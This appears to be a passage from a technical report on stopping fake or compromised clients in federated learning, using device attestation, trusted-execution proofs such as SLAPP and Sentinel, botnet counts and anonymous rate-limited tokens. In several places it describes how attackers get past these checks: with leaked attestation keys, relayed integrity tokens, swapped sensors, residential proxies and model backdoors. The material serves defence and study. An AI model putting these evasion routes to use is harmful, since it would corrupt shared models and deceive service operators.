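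Basic integrity is too weak to show that a phone is genuine. Google states in *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that it cannot guarantee that a phone with only this label is not a proxy for a virtual copy of Android. Strong integrity is safer but excludes honest users. When Google added the one-year update rule in May 2025, it estimated that about 14.5 per cent fewer responses would include the strong label. If a pool has 100,000 honest phones and an attacker has 1,000 fully updated ones, turning away 14.5 per cent of the honest phones raises the attacker's share from 0.99 to 1.16 per cent. The rule is still worthwhile if it also keeps out a few hundred hacked phones.

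An app can request a verdict in two ways. For a standard request, the app prepares in advance and then gets each token within a few hundred milliseconds. Google Play stores some of the data on the phone and prevents tokens from being reused. A classic request takes a few seconds and runs a fresh check, but the operator must prevent token reuse itself. According to Google's *Make a classic API request*, the server should generate an unpredictable value, have the app include it in the request, and accept it only once.

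Either kind of request can also contain a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the data the app is sending. A federated client could include a hash of its update, so that nobody could attach its token to a different update. By default an app may make only 10,000 requests a day across all its users, which would cover two cohorts of 5,000 phones, but operators can ask for a higher limit.

The server also has to decide how old a token may be. Germany's interior ministry proposes a window from −1 to +5 minutes in its guidelines for a digital wallet. This short window makes it hard to save stolen tokens for later use, but an attacker can still pass them on at once. The guidelines also require strong integrity on Android 13 or later.

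Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a common attack in which abusers generate valid results on real phones and pass them to bots on emulators. Play Integrity can report how many tokens the app has requested on a device in the last hour. For standard requests, the lowest level covers up to ten tokens and the highest starts above 50. These levels help detect attacks that need many tokens quickly, but a federated client may need only one a day. A phone that produces ten tokens an hour could therefore supply 240 bots a day while staying at the lowest level.

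Device recall, a feature still in beta, is more useful here. It lets the operator store three yes-or-no values for each device, which remain after the app is reinstalled or the phone is reset. If the server sets one when a phone enrols, it can refuse a second enrolment from the same phone. Each fake client would then need its own phone, though the rule would also exclude honest people who buy used phones that had already enrolled.

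Google advises against relying on Play Integrity alone. Elliott and Lynch report that apps using its features have on average 80 per cent less unauthorised usage than other apps. An operator cannot derive a bound on the attacker fraction from this figure, because it does not give the level of abuse that remains, and apps that adopt the service may differ from others in other ways.

### Apple's App Attest

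Apple's equivalent uses one thorough check and many quick ones. For the thorough check, the app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, Apple's protected processor, as A-SIT Plus describes. It then obtains a challenge from the server and asks Apple to attest the key. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server should verify that the certificates in the result lead to Apple's root and that the result matches the challenge, the key and the app's identity. The result also shows how the app reached the device, for instance through the App Store or as a test version.

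The server stores the public key. The app then signs each later request and a new challenge with the private key. Apple calls the result an assertion. Each assertion includes a counter that must be higher than the last, so the server can reject a copied assertion. In federated learning, a phone could attest its key when it enrols and send an assertion with every update.

The fields Apple lists for iPhone attestation identify the key, the app and its version, but not the security patch level or boot state, which Android's key attestation reports. The server also receives a receipt that it can use to ask Apple how many keys a device has attested. Apple offers this count to help detect a compromised device that signs for many modified copies of an app. A high count would be evidence against a claim that clients have separate owners, but an attacker who uses each phone once would not raise it.

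### What a valid attestation supports

If the attestation keys are secret and the secure hardware works, a valid result supports the claim that a genuine device was running the operator's unmodified app at the time of the check. On Android, a result that includes device integrity or a verified boot state also shows that the phone started with an unmodified system. This rules out the cheapest fake clients, which are ordinary emulators and scripts that imitate the app.

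An attestation describes a phone only at the moment it is made. If a server attests a phone at enrolment and next selects it six months later, the owner may have unlocked the bootloader in the meantime, or malware may have taken control. The operator can shorten this gap by requiring a new attestation in every round. But the boot state describes how the phone started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system can take control of the app's memory without changing any file that the phone verifies, and the next attestation could still be valid. Recent patches reduce this risk only for flaws that the manufacturer already knows about.

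Attestation also doesn't show how many people own the devices, because every phone in a rack owned by one person would pass. Device recall and similar features can limit a phone to one identity, but they do not show that two phones have the same owner.

An attacker can still feed false data to an unmodified app, for example by typing the same phrase into a keyboard thousands of times. Play Integrity can warn the operator about other apps with permission to control the phone, but the warning does not cover accessibility tools that Google has reviewed or a machine that physically presses the keys.

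### SLAPP: proof from the sensor to the update

Researchers have tried to close part of the gap by attesting the training itself. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) presents SLAPP, a system for small connected devices such as smart meters. These devices contain ARM microcontrollers, simple processors that often include a security feature called TrustZone-M. It divides the chip into a Secure World, which holds the keys and a small amount of trusted code, and a Non-Secure World for everything else.

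SLAPP extends proof of execution, in which a device proves that it ran a given function from start to finish and that an output came from that run. Proof of execution does not allow the function to take inputs from the server or use data from earlier runs. Training needs both, because it starts from the server's current model and uses readings that the device collected over days. SLAPP's proof of stateful execution covers both without revealing the readings to the server.

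A run begins when the server sends a signed request that names the function and contains its inputs and a counter. The Secure World verifies the signature and checks that the counter is higher than in any earlier request. It then switches off interrupts so that no other program can interrupt the run, and computes a hash of the device's entire program memory. The function runs in the Non-Secure World. Before it uses the stored data, it must call the Secure World, which compares a hash of the data with the one it saved after the last approved run. When the function has finished with the data, the Secure World saves a new hash. Finally, the Secure World signs the memory hash, the request and the output together. The server can detect any change to the program memory by comparing the signed memory hash with the expected one.

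For federated learning, the server first tells the device to empty its data set. It then requests sensor readings one at a time, and the device adds each reading to the data set with its own proof. When there are enough readings, the server requests training. If every proof is valid, the update came from the correct training code, run on readings that the correct sensor code took. If someone altered the data between two runs, the saved hash no longer matches.

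Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a smart meter on a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. It trained a model with eight neurons to predict the next hour's electricity use from 120 hourly readings. The training request took 3.76 seconds, of which training took 3.07 and the proof 0.65, mostly for hashing the program memory. The proof therefore added about a fifth to the training time. This extra time is nearly fixed, so the percentage falls as training gets longer. In another test, with about 23 seconds of training, the extra 0.6 seconds added only 2.6 per cent.

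Each sensor reading took 0.68 seconds, although the sensor code ran for only 8 milliseconds. The 120 readings took about 82 seconds, far more than the training, but this hardly matters because they were spread over five days. The trusted code occupied 17.4 KB of storage and 4.7 KB of working memory. Putting the whole training program in the Secure World would have taken 71.3 KB of storage and 32 KB of working memory, and a bug in that program could have exposed the keys. The server checked the proofs of 500 clients and combined their models in under a second.

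These figures are for a version in which the device and server share a secret key. In a simpler test, a run took 0.67 seconds with a shared key, about 1 second with ordinary digital signatures, and about 20 seconds with signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

SLAPP detected both simulated attacks on federated learning, one that changed the stored readings before training and one that changed the trained model before it reached the server. It also detected four attacks on a related method of collecting private statistics, including replacing the sensor code and altering the final result. These tests confirm that the prototype works as designed against those six attacks, but they cannot give a detection rate because the designers chose the attacks. The security argument is stronger evidence because it covers any attack on the device's ordinary software.

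Under that argument, SLAPP needs no limit on the attacker fraction. If malware took over the ordinary software on every smart meter, it could stop the meters from answering but could not submit a poisoned update. The argument depends on the training code having no exploitable bugs and the Secure World working correctly. The server must also know the exact contents of each device's program memory, which is realistic for a meter with one program but much harder for phones, whose owners install different apps.

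The server also needs each device's output to verify the proof, which conflicts with secure aggregation. SLAPP can prove any function, so in principle the device could apply secure aggregation's masking inside the proven code and have the Secure World sign the masked result, but the prototype does not do this.

### Sentinel: a record of the training run

Sentinel is for more powerful devices. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed it for military and other critical uses, where attackers might hack devices in the field. The operator adds monitoring instructions to the training code. While the code runs, a recorder in the TEE logs its control flow, meaning the order of its jumps, function calls and returns. The recorder also monitors critical variables. Settings such as the learning rate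 must stay fixed, as must the training data once loaded. The model's parameters may change only through the proper training steps.

At the end of a round, the TEE signs the log, the update and the server's challenge for that round. The server compares the log with the path that correct training would take and discards the update if they differ. Many earlier systems compress the log into a hash. Zhang and colleagues send it in full, which lets the server stop checking at the first mismatch. The full log stays manageable because training repeats the same few steps.

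They measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The table gives results for one pass over 256 training examples, averaged over 64 runs.

| Task | Time without Sentinel | Time with Sentinel | Increase | Size of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clothing pictures | 15.71 s | 18.70 s | 19% | 119 KB |
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR10 photographs | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 20% | 119 KB |
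| Small image network, CIFAR10 photographs | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 17% | 16 KB |
| Text network, film reviews | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 9% | 10 KB |

Memory use rose by less than 1 per cent, and the server took at most 6.3 milliseconds to verify a log. The log roughly doubles in size when the number of examples doubles. If that continues, a phone that trains MobileNetV3 on 600 pictures for five passes would send about 1.4 MB, and a cohort of 5,000 phones about 7 GB per round. A large service could handle that, but the upload would be a burden for users with slow connections.

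Zhang and colleagues tested their defence, Sentinel, by simulating 100 clients over 30 rounds under two attacks. In one, the attacker redirected the program to a malicious training step. In the other, the program followed its normal path but the attacker replaced the honest update with a harmful one. Each attack had one version that planted a backdoor and another that only damaged the model. The backdoor failed against Sentinel in all eight combinations of attack, data set and data split. Under Krum it worked on at least 97.8 per cent of the test images, and under FLTrust on between 0.1 and 49.5 per cent.

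The results are less informative about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write that Sentinel was the most accurate defence against the damaging attacks, but their figures include exceptions. When every client had the same mix of CIFAR10 classes and the attacker redirected the program, the median reached 68.5 per cent accuracy and Sentinel 67.2. The paper also does not report what share of the 100 clients was malicious, so an operator cannot tell how many attackers the other rules faced.

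Both attacks tamper with what Sentinel records. The tests did not include a client that loads false data and then trains correctly. Sentinel would probably accept such a client, because it protects the data only after loading. Zhu and colleagues' Sybils, which trained normally on poisoned images, would pass the same check. SLAPP goes further, since it traces the data back to the sensor. Sentinel also relies on more trusted software, including the privileged code that controls access to memory, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who takes over the operating system kernel.

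### When the attacker holds the device

SLAPP and Sentinel are both designed to stop attackers who come in through software. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Zhang and colleagues offer no direct defence against such attacks, but suggest that odd patterns in the log may reveal some. Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable if the attacker is remote and the person holding the device is honest. In cross-device learning, however, that person may be the attacker, with plenty of time, tools and privacy to tamper with the hardware.

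An attacker could try to extract the signing key. In SLAPP every device has its own key, so one extraction lets the attacker forge the updates of only one client, and controlling 100 clients requires breaking into 100 devices. With Android's older batch keys, a single extracted key can produce statements for any number of phones. Individual keys do not make extraction impossible, but they make the effort grow with the number of clients, which an operator can use when estimating the attacker fraction.

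An attacker often doesn't need the key. In the SLAPP prototype, the smart meter's sensor is a separate module connected to the board. An attacker could replace it with a circuit that sends invented readings, and the board would process them correctly and sign a valid proof. More simply, the attacker could leave the device alone and stage what it measures, by running a heater at odd hours or holding a printed picture in front of a camera. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes state that manipulating a device's surroundings is out of scope.

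They suggest combining SLAPP with a robust aggregation rule to limit the damage from such attackers. The rule still assumes a bound on the fraction of attackers, but the operator no longer has to count devices with hacked software, only those whose holders tamper with the hardware or stage false data. In the prototype, staging five days of false readings takes five days, and the attacker needs a separate device for each client. A replacement circuit removes most of this labour, but the attacker is still limited by the number of devices that one person can obtain and enrol.

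## Field measurements of attestation and of compromised devices

SLAPP and Sentinel ran on boards that their designers had set up. For devices in ordinary use, surveys of which apps attest their users' phones and reports of leaked attestation keys provide evidence about whether clients are genuine. Counts of the devices that botnets control help estimate how many genuine devices attackers have taken over.

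### How many apps use attestation

*AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) measured how many Android apps refer to Google's two attestation services, Play Integrity and its predecessor SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025. The sample was 125,421 apps downloaded in April 2025 from AndroZoo, a research archive at the University of Luxembourg. It consisted of apps with at least a million downloads; banking, cryptocurrency and government apps, picked out by name; 20,000 games; and 20,000 random apps.

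The researchers wrote small sample apps that used SafetyNet, Play Integrity or neither. They compiled each one with and without obfuscation, which scrambles the names in a program's code, and noted which text survived. They then searched every downloaded app for that text. The last column of the table is derived from their counts.

| Category | Apps | Refer to neither service | SafetyNet only, among apps that refer to either | Play Integrity, among all apps |
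|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 1.2% |
| Random | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% |

About 90 per cent of apps refer to neither service, and outside the popular group most of the rest refer only to SafetyNet, which no longer works. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never used SafetyNet for anything important or let users in when the check fails. A federated server that let clients in when the check failed would admit every emulator as soon as the attestation service stopped working.

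Developers were slow to replace SafetyNet. Across 4,271 versions of the 814 government apps, MacDonald and Herwig found nine that moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity, seven that dropped SafetyNet without a replacement, and 90 that still referred only to SafetyNet. More than half of the government apps had gone over two and a half years without an update.

An app can also use Play Integrity without protecting its own server. MacDonald and Herwig decompiled the 7,334 apps with Play Integrity markers and found code that calls the service in 6,281 of them. In 1,721 of those, the calls came only from libraries made by Google or other companies, most commonly Google's Firebase Authentication, which handles logins. Such a library often protects its provider's server, so a phone could attest itself at every login while the server that collects model updates never receives a verdict.

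Banking apps that do not call Play Integrity do not seem to make up for it with other defences. Only 52 per cent of them check for signs of rooting, which gives a phone's user full control of the system, compared with 86 per cent of the banking apps that do call it.

Static analysis reads an app's code without running it, so it cannot show whether the server verifies the verdict, which label it requires, or how it treats a phone that fails. It also counts code that never runs. MacDonald and Herwig found the Play Integrity library in 1,042 apps but found no code that called it. The last column is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of apps that enforce a Play Integrity verdict. The study leaves out the separate attestation services of Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, and apps that use Android's key attestation directly.

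Direct key attestation is rarer still. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) examined 490,119 apps for calls to Android's secure key storage and compared the results with the data collection that developers declare on Google Play. Of the apps that declare collecting sensitive data, 56.3 per cent never use secure hardware, and only 5.0 per cent refer to StrongBox. These figures overstate the apps' own use, because a single reference counts as use and 94.7 per cent of the places where apps create such keys are in third-party code. The 2025 version of *KeyDroid* counts 2,724 requests for key attestation, or 0.98 per cent of all keys. Even if every request came from a different app, under 0.6 per cent of the apps would request attestation. An earlier scan, in January 2021, found key attestation in five of 112,886 apps.

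Neither survey reports separately on apps that use federated learning. Gboard and Siri belong to the companies that run the attestation services, so we can infer little about them from the averages. The figures are more relevant to a smaller operator that adds federated learning to an ordinary app, since the app probably has no attestation yet. Such an operator needs its own server records showing that it rejects clients without a valid verdict.

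### Leaked attestation keys

An operator who enforces attestation can still admit fake clients if a batch key leaks. Manufacturers had to install batch keys on every phone from Android 8 onwards, as Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*. Phones share each key for privacy, since a key unique to one phone would let every service recognise that phone.

According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, manufacturers normally store the attestation key in an encrypted form that only one phone's secure hardware can read. Some have shipped phones with unencrypted keys, which are meant for testing. Google's certification rules forbid this, but Google cannot fully automate the check and relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

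A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys are of little use for spreading malware, because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and extra infrastructure, and phishing is cheaper. It adds that the keys matter most to someone who controls the device. An attacker who creates fake clients controls all of them, so its reassurance about malware does not apply to federated learning.

Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, by spotting keys on social media and other public sites, and through reports from researchers. It usually revokes keys within several days, counted from when it discovers the leak. A-SIT Plus mentions anecdotal community reports that traded keys commonly last from days to a couple of weeks once they are in wide use. Licel, a security company, gives a longer time in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026). It states that it sees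 misused keys two months earlier on average, apparently meaning two months before Google revokes them.

These figures can all be right because they count from different moments, namely Google's discovery of a leak, wide use of the key, and the first misuse that Licel notices. Licel sells its warnings, so it gains from a long delay, and nobody independent has confirmed its figure. For the attacker fraction, the relevant delay runs from the first fake client to the revocation, so two months is the safer planning figure.

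A server can add its own delay by checking the revocation list too rarely. In the Android code of Chan's *Store certificate revocation status locally*, a phone without an internet connection may accept another device's certificate if that certificate passed a revocation check within the past 30 days. This is a reasonable compromise for an offline phone, but a federated server does not need it.

As an example of what such delays allow, suppose a service has a million honest phones and an attacker uses one leaked key to enrol 2,000 fake clients a day. The fake clients would make up 1.4 per cent of the pool after a week and 10.7 per cent after two months. They would all pass the check, and an audit done the month before the leak would have found none of them.

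The operator can look for signs of a leaked attestation key by counting the clients that share each key. If a batch contains 100,000 phones and 2 per cent of their owners use the service, about 2,000 clients should share its key, and 30,000 would be a clear warning. The normal count varies with where the phones are sold and who buys them, so an attacker with several leaked keys could add a modest number of fake clients under each without being noticed.

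Capping the number of clients per attestation key limits how many fakes an attacker can enrol. With a cap of 4,000, an attacker who holds five leaked keys can enrol at most 20,000 fakes, or about 2 per cent of a pool with a million honest clients. The operator has to estimate how many leaked keys the attacker might hold, and the cap would turn away honest users if the app became unusually popular among owners of one model. The operator also needs the attestation certificates to count clients per key, and Play Integrity does not provide them.

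Revocation also hurts honest users. In the example above, a server that expelled every client under the leaked key would lose about 2,000 honest phones along with the fakes.

Remotely provisioned phones avoid this problem, and the 2026 change of root certificate makes them easy to recognise. Google scheduled the new root to start signing certificates on 1 February and planned for all remotely provisioned phones to use only that root by 10 April. Phones with factory keys cannot switch, so a certificate chain that leads to the old root now indicates a factory key, which many fake clients might share.

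An operator could use this to apply caps only to clients under the old root, and to report what share of the pool still depends on factory keys. That share should fall as people replace their phones. Rejecting all factory keys immediately would be excessive because, according to A-SIT Plus, many older phones store them securely.

Flawed cryptography can also expose keys. For example, poor random numbers can let an outsider calculate a signing key from its signatures. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) collected trillions of outputs from the secure key storage of half a billion Android devices to look for weak implementations. Few organisations other than Google could run a survey of that size, so operators depend on Google to find such flaws and act on them.

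In 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors, so attesting a cross-silo member's server offers little protection if the member tampers with the machine.

### Honest devices that fail the check

Attestation can also reject honest users. Play Integrity checks that require the manufacturer's own system reject GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. The GrapheneOS project says this happens because it does not license Google's apps and has nothing to do with security.

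The project has an obvious interest in servers accepting its system, but its technical argument is sound. A phone's hardware can still sign a statement that it started GrapheneOS, with the boot state given as "self-signed". GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints of its signing keys, so a server that uses key attestation can accept GrapheneOS and reject other modified systems. The project lists fingerprints only for models that still get proper security updates.

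GrapheneOS adds that Play Integrity still passes some low-quality phones whose hardware attestation doesn't work. An operator who relies on Play Integrity alone could therefore turn away a well-secured phone and admit one that provides no hardware evidence.

The project also recommends pinning, in which the server stores the key a phone presented when it enrolled and requires the same key later. An attacker then can't use a key leaked from another phone to impersonate that client. Pinning doesn't stop an attacker from enrolling a new fake client with a leaked key, which is the more likely attack on a federated service.

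Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) treats this exclusion as a consumer-rights problem. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, criticises reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, an experimental Google service that will let companies block users of independent Android versions. He notes that people choose these versions to avoid tracking and advertising. A federated service that promises privacy could therefore reject some of the people who care about it most, and its model would learn nothing from their data.

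The effect on the attacker fraction depends on how many hostile clients the same rule removes. If attackers hold a share a of the pool, and a check removes a fraction e of the honest clients and c of the hostile ones, the attackers' new share is

a(1 − c)/(a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − e))

The attackers' share falls if c is larger than e and rises if c is smaller. Excluding GrapheneOS hardly changes this share unless many of a service's users run that system. If attackers hold 1 per cent of the pool and a rule removes 1 per cent of the honest clients but none of the hostile ones, the attackers' share rises to 1.01 per cent.

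A stricter rule that required a secure element, the separate chip behind StrongBox, would have a larger effect. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 45 per cent of Android devices had one in 2023, so the rule would shrink a pool of 100,000 honest phones to about 45,000. An attacker with 1,000 phones that have the chip would then hold 2.2 per cent of the pool instead of 0.99 per cent. The rule would reduce the attacker's share only if it removed more than 55 per cent of the hostile clients. Attestation would also be slow, because Android creates a new key pair each time, and Blessing and colleagues measured over nine seconds to create one in StrongBox on a Pixel 8.

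### How many devices botnets control

A genuine device can still be under an attacker's control. The largest recent counts of such devices come from botnets, most of them built from cheap Android TV boxes. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports that BADBOX 2.0 compromised over 10 million devices with preinstalled malware and used them mainly for advertising fraud. The security firm HUMAN, which investigated the botnet with Google, counted over 1 million, according to PC Gamer's *Google begins legal action against BadBox 2.0*. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) puts another botnet, Kimwolf, at more than 2 million TV boxes.

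A device's manufacturer can be the attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese company, built a backdoor into its set-top boxes and sold criminals access to them. Google and its partners shut the botnet down in late October 2026, when it included more than 1.3 million boxes. The security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices of 206 models between June and October, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Google estimates it also cut off at least 10 million other devices, which Videostrong's customers had infected by other routes.

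*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android has over three billion active devices. The table compares the counts with that total and includes NetNut, a service that sends its customers' internet traffic through other people's devices. Google estimates that NetNut uses at least 2 million devices.

| Botnet or network | Devices | Share of three billion |
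|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0, Google's count | over 10 million | 0.33% |
| BADBOX 2.0, HUMAN's count | over 1 million | 0.03% |
| XCPE, TrendAI's count | 1.47 million | 0.05% |
| Other devices infected by XCPE's customers | at least 10 million | 0.33% |
| Kimwolf | over 2 million | 0.07% |
| NetNut | at least 2 million | 0.07% |

These counts add up to about 25 million devices, or 0.85 per cent, using Google's figure for BADBOX 2.0. Some devices are probably counted more than once, because malware from several groups can infect the same box and Google has seen proxy companies buy capacity from competitors after losing their own devices. The total also leaves out botnets that nobody has found. Google calls the size of such networks extremely hard to estimate, and the two counts of BADBOX 2.0 differ by a factor of ten.

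If a service's clients are a fair sample of Android devices, these figures support Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that compromised devices are rare. The largest botnet in the table holds about a third of one per cent, and separate criminal groups would have to cooperate to reach the total. The smallest malicious share in Mozaffari and colleagues' experiments was 5 per cent, about 15 times the largest botnet's share.

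Few services have such a sample, though. A phone keyboard has almost no TV boxes in its pool, so its compromise rate should be lower. The rate would be much higher for a service that learns from what people watch on cheap TV boxes, because the botnets include millions of those boxes, which are only a small part of all Android devices.

Availability can raise the figure too, because many TV boxes stay online all day. If honest devices are available 5 per cent of the time and infected ones always are, infected devices that make up 0.33 per cent of the pool become 6.3 per cent of the clients the server can choose from.

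Attestation should keep many of these boxes out. Google describes the BADBOX 2.0 devices as uncertified, meaning that they run open-source Android without Google's security protections, and Claremont Graduate University (2025) says the botnet mainly targets low-cost models of this kind. ThaiCERT says the same of Kimwolf's boxes. An uncertified box can't meet the conditions for Play Integrity's device label, so a server that requires the label rejects it, infected or not. Without BADBOX 2.0 and Kimwolf, the total is about 13.5 million devices, or 0.45 per cent, some of which may also be uncertified.

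Certification can miss compromised devices, as it did with the XCPE botnet. Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes* describes Videostrong as a certified manufacturer. According to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), the company got past Google's certification tests by loading the malicious code only after a box had started for the first time. According to Zorz's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), Google has since banned Videostrong from making certified devices, changed how it reviews manufacturers and tightened firmware checks for certified Android TV devices.

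Attestation offers little help against a dishonest manufacturer. A verified boot state confirms that a device started with the software its manufacturer signed, and in this case the manufacturer had put the backdoor in that software. An operator may still get some warning, because XCPE switched off Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, and Play Integrity can report that on request. But the backdoor ran with system privileges, so the people controlling it might have found a way to falsify the report.

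XCPE also gave its operators the access that Mozaffari and colleagues assume for their cheapest attacker, who rents hacked devices and installs the target app on each. The Hacker News reports that XCPE's operators could install apps without the owner's knowledge, and that Google saw them send keystrokes to the boxes. A client set up this way would be a genuine device running an unmodified app, but no real person would be producing its data.

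IPIDEA, a proxy network that Google disrupted in January 2026, had hijacked smartphones as well as set-top boxes and desktop computers, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026). Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* describes Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of some Android devices. It infects the process that starts every Android app, so the attacker controls all of them, including any federated client. If the manufacturer signed firmware that already contained the backdoor, the device would report a verified boot state.

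Boxes that cannot pass attestation can still help an attacker. Most of the modules that criminals loaded through XCPE turned the boxes into residential proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. An attacker with a leaked attestation key could run a thousand fake clients in one place and route each one through a different household, so an operator who counted home internet addresses would see a thousand separate users.

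## Enrolment checks, rate limits and the price of a fake identity

Home internet addresses are a poor way to count people because an attacker can rent them in bulk. To tie each identity to one owner, an operator has to ask for something harder to get when a client enrols, such as a contract, an account or phone number, proof that the applicant is a distinct person, or a deposit. It can also accept an anonymous credential, which hides the client's name but limits how often the client may contribute.

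| Check at enrolment | What stands behind each identity | Claim it supports | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and certificate | A legal entity, such as a hospital or bank | Genuineness and separate owners | The operator knows every member by name |
| Account or phone number | An account or number that takes some money or effort to get | Separate owners, weakly | The operator can link training to a person |
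| Proof of being a distinct person | A human being, through an identity document, a face scan or a meeting | Separate owners | Someone has to handle documents or biometric data |
| Deposit | Money | None directly, though it makes each identity dearer | A payment trail |
| Anonymous credential with a cap | Whatever the issuer checked first | The same claim as that first check | Small, if the parties do not pool their records |

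None of the five supports the claim that few clients are compromised. Malware that takes over a phone also gets the owner's account, number and credentials, and a dishonest employee can use a hospital's certificate.

Requiring users to prove they are distinct people comes closest to establishing that clients have separate owners, but an attacker can still pay a thousand people to enrol and hand over their accounts. It is also the most burdensome check for users, and few would scan a passport so that their keyboard can learn new words.

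### Certificates for known members

Contracts and certificates suit cross-silo groups. Tertulino and colleagues built an enrolment check of this kind for their ten simulated hospitals. An issuer, such as a licensing board, checks a hospital's licence and signs a credential that contains the hospital's blockchain address, an issue date and an expiry date. In each round, the hospital posts a fingerprint of its update from that address and sends the update to the server. The server uses only updates that match a fingerprint from an approved address.

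The researchers tried to add 2, 5, 10 and 15 Sybils, which would have made up 17, 33, 50 and 60 per cent of participants. Without the gate, the AUC of plain averaging fell to 0.83 with two Sybils and 0.57 with five. With the gate, the AUC stayed at 0.87 throughout, the same as without an attack. The registry rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training, and rejected forged, expired and revoked credentials.

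Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds by construction, because they gave the Sybils no credentials. The simulation cannot show how hard it is to obtain a credential for a nonexistent hospital, because that depends on how carefully the issuer checks applicants. The records also all came from one hospital system rather than from separate institutions.

Their test of insiders is more informative. From round 10, the hospital with the most data trained on reversed outcomes while holding a valid credential. With the gate and plain averaging, two of three runs ended with an AUC of 0.89 and 0.87, but the third fell to 0.48. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed outcomes, the mean AUC was 0.41. Replacing the average with the median kept the AUC at 0.89 in both cases. No identity check would reveal such a member, so a consortium needs a robust aggregation rule as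 well as a gate. The researchers did not test insiders who collude or who exaggerate how much data they hold.

Tertulino and colleagues note that ordinary certificates, checked by the server, would exclude Sybils just as well as the blockchain gate, at almost no cost. The blockchain gives every member a record to audit, which matters if the hospitals do not trust whoever runs the server. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that the blockchain costs about $28 per round of ten hospitals on Ethereum's main network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

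Some consortia may also want to hide which member sent which update. *AnoFel* (2023) proposes that the source of each data set, such as a hospital, certify it, and that clients then take part anonymously. The certificates limit Sybils by stopping attackers from enrolling invented data, but again only if the sources certify honestly.

### Limiting a phone without naming it

With rate-limited anonymous tokens, an operator doesn't need to record each phone's permanent identifier, which would reveal exactly who contributed what. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the protocol behind these tokens, Privacy Pass, and *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) applies the idea to data collection from phones. The phone deals with an attester that knows the device, an issuer that signs tokens, and the training server.

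1. The phone identifies itself to the attester, for instance with a device attestation. The attester looks up how many tokens the phone has had that day and refuses if it has reached the cap.
2. The phone picks a random 32-byte number. It then blinds the number, which means scrambling it with a second random number that only the phone knows.
3. The issuer signs the blinded number without learning the original.
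4. The phone removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and the signature together are the token.
5. The phone stores the token and later sends it with a model update.
6. The server verifies the signature and looks for the number in its list of used ones. It accepts the update only if the number is new.

An issuer can sign a number without seeing it. In RSA, a common signature method, the issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a public number. Suppose the secret power is 7 and the public number is 33. To get a signature on 4, the phone picks 2 as its blinding number and sends 4 × 2³ = 32, where the exponent 3 is public. The issuer computes 32⁷, whose remainder is 32, and returns it. The phone divides by 2 and gets 16, which is the signature on 4. Anyone can verify it, because 16³ = 4,096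 leaves a remainder of 4. The issuer saw neither 4 nor 16. Real systems do the same with numbers of more than 600 digits.

The attester can identify the phone but can't see which updates it sends, while the issuer knows what the tokens are for but not which phone has them. This privacy protection can fail if the two collude. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) makes this criticism of Apple's version, Private Access Tokens. Timing can also reveal which phone sent an update if the phone fetches a token a minute before using it, so phones should request tokens at random times and store them.

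A token costs about half a kilobyte of traffic, which is negligible beside a model update, and it works alongside secure aggregation.

If each phone can use at most c tokens a day, an attacker with m phones can send at most m × c updates a day, even by passing the tokens to scripts. The cap on tokens should therefore be close to what honest phones use. Suppose 100,000 honest phones contribute once a day each and an attacker has 1,000 phones. The attacker can send about 1 per cent of the updates with a cap of one, and about 9 per cent with a cap of ten.

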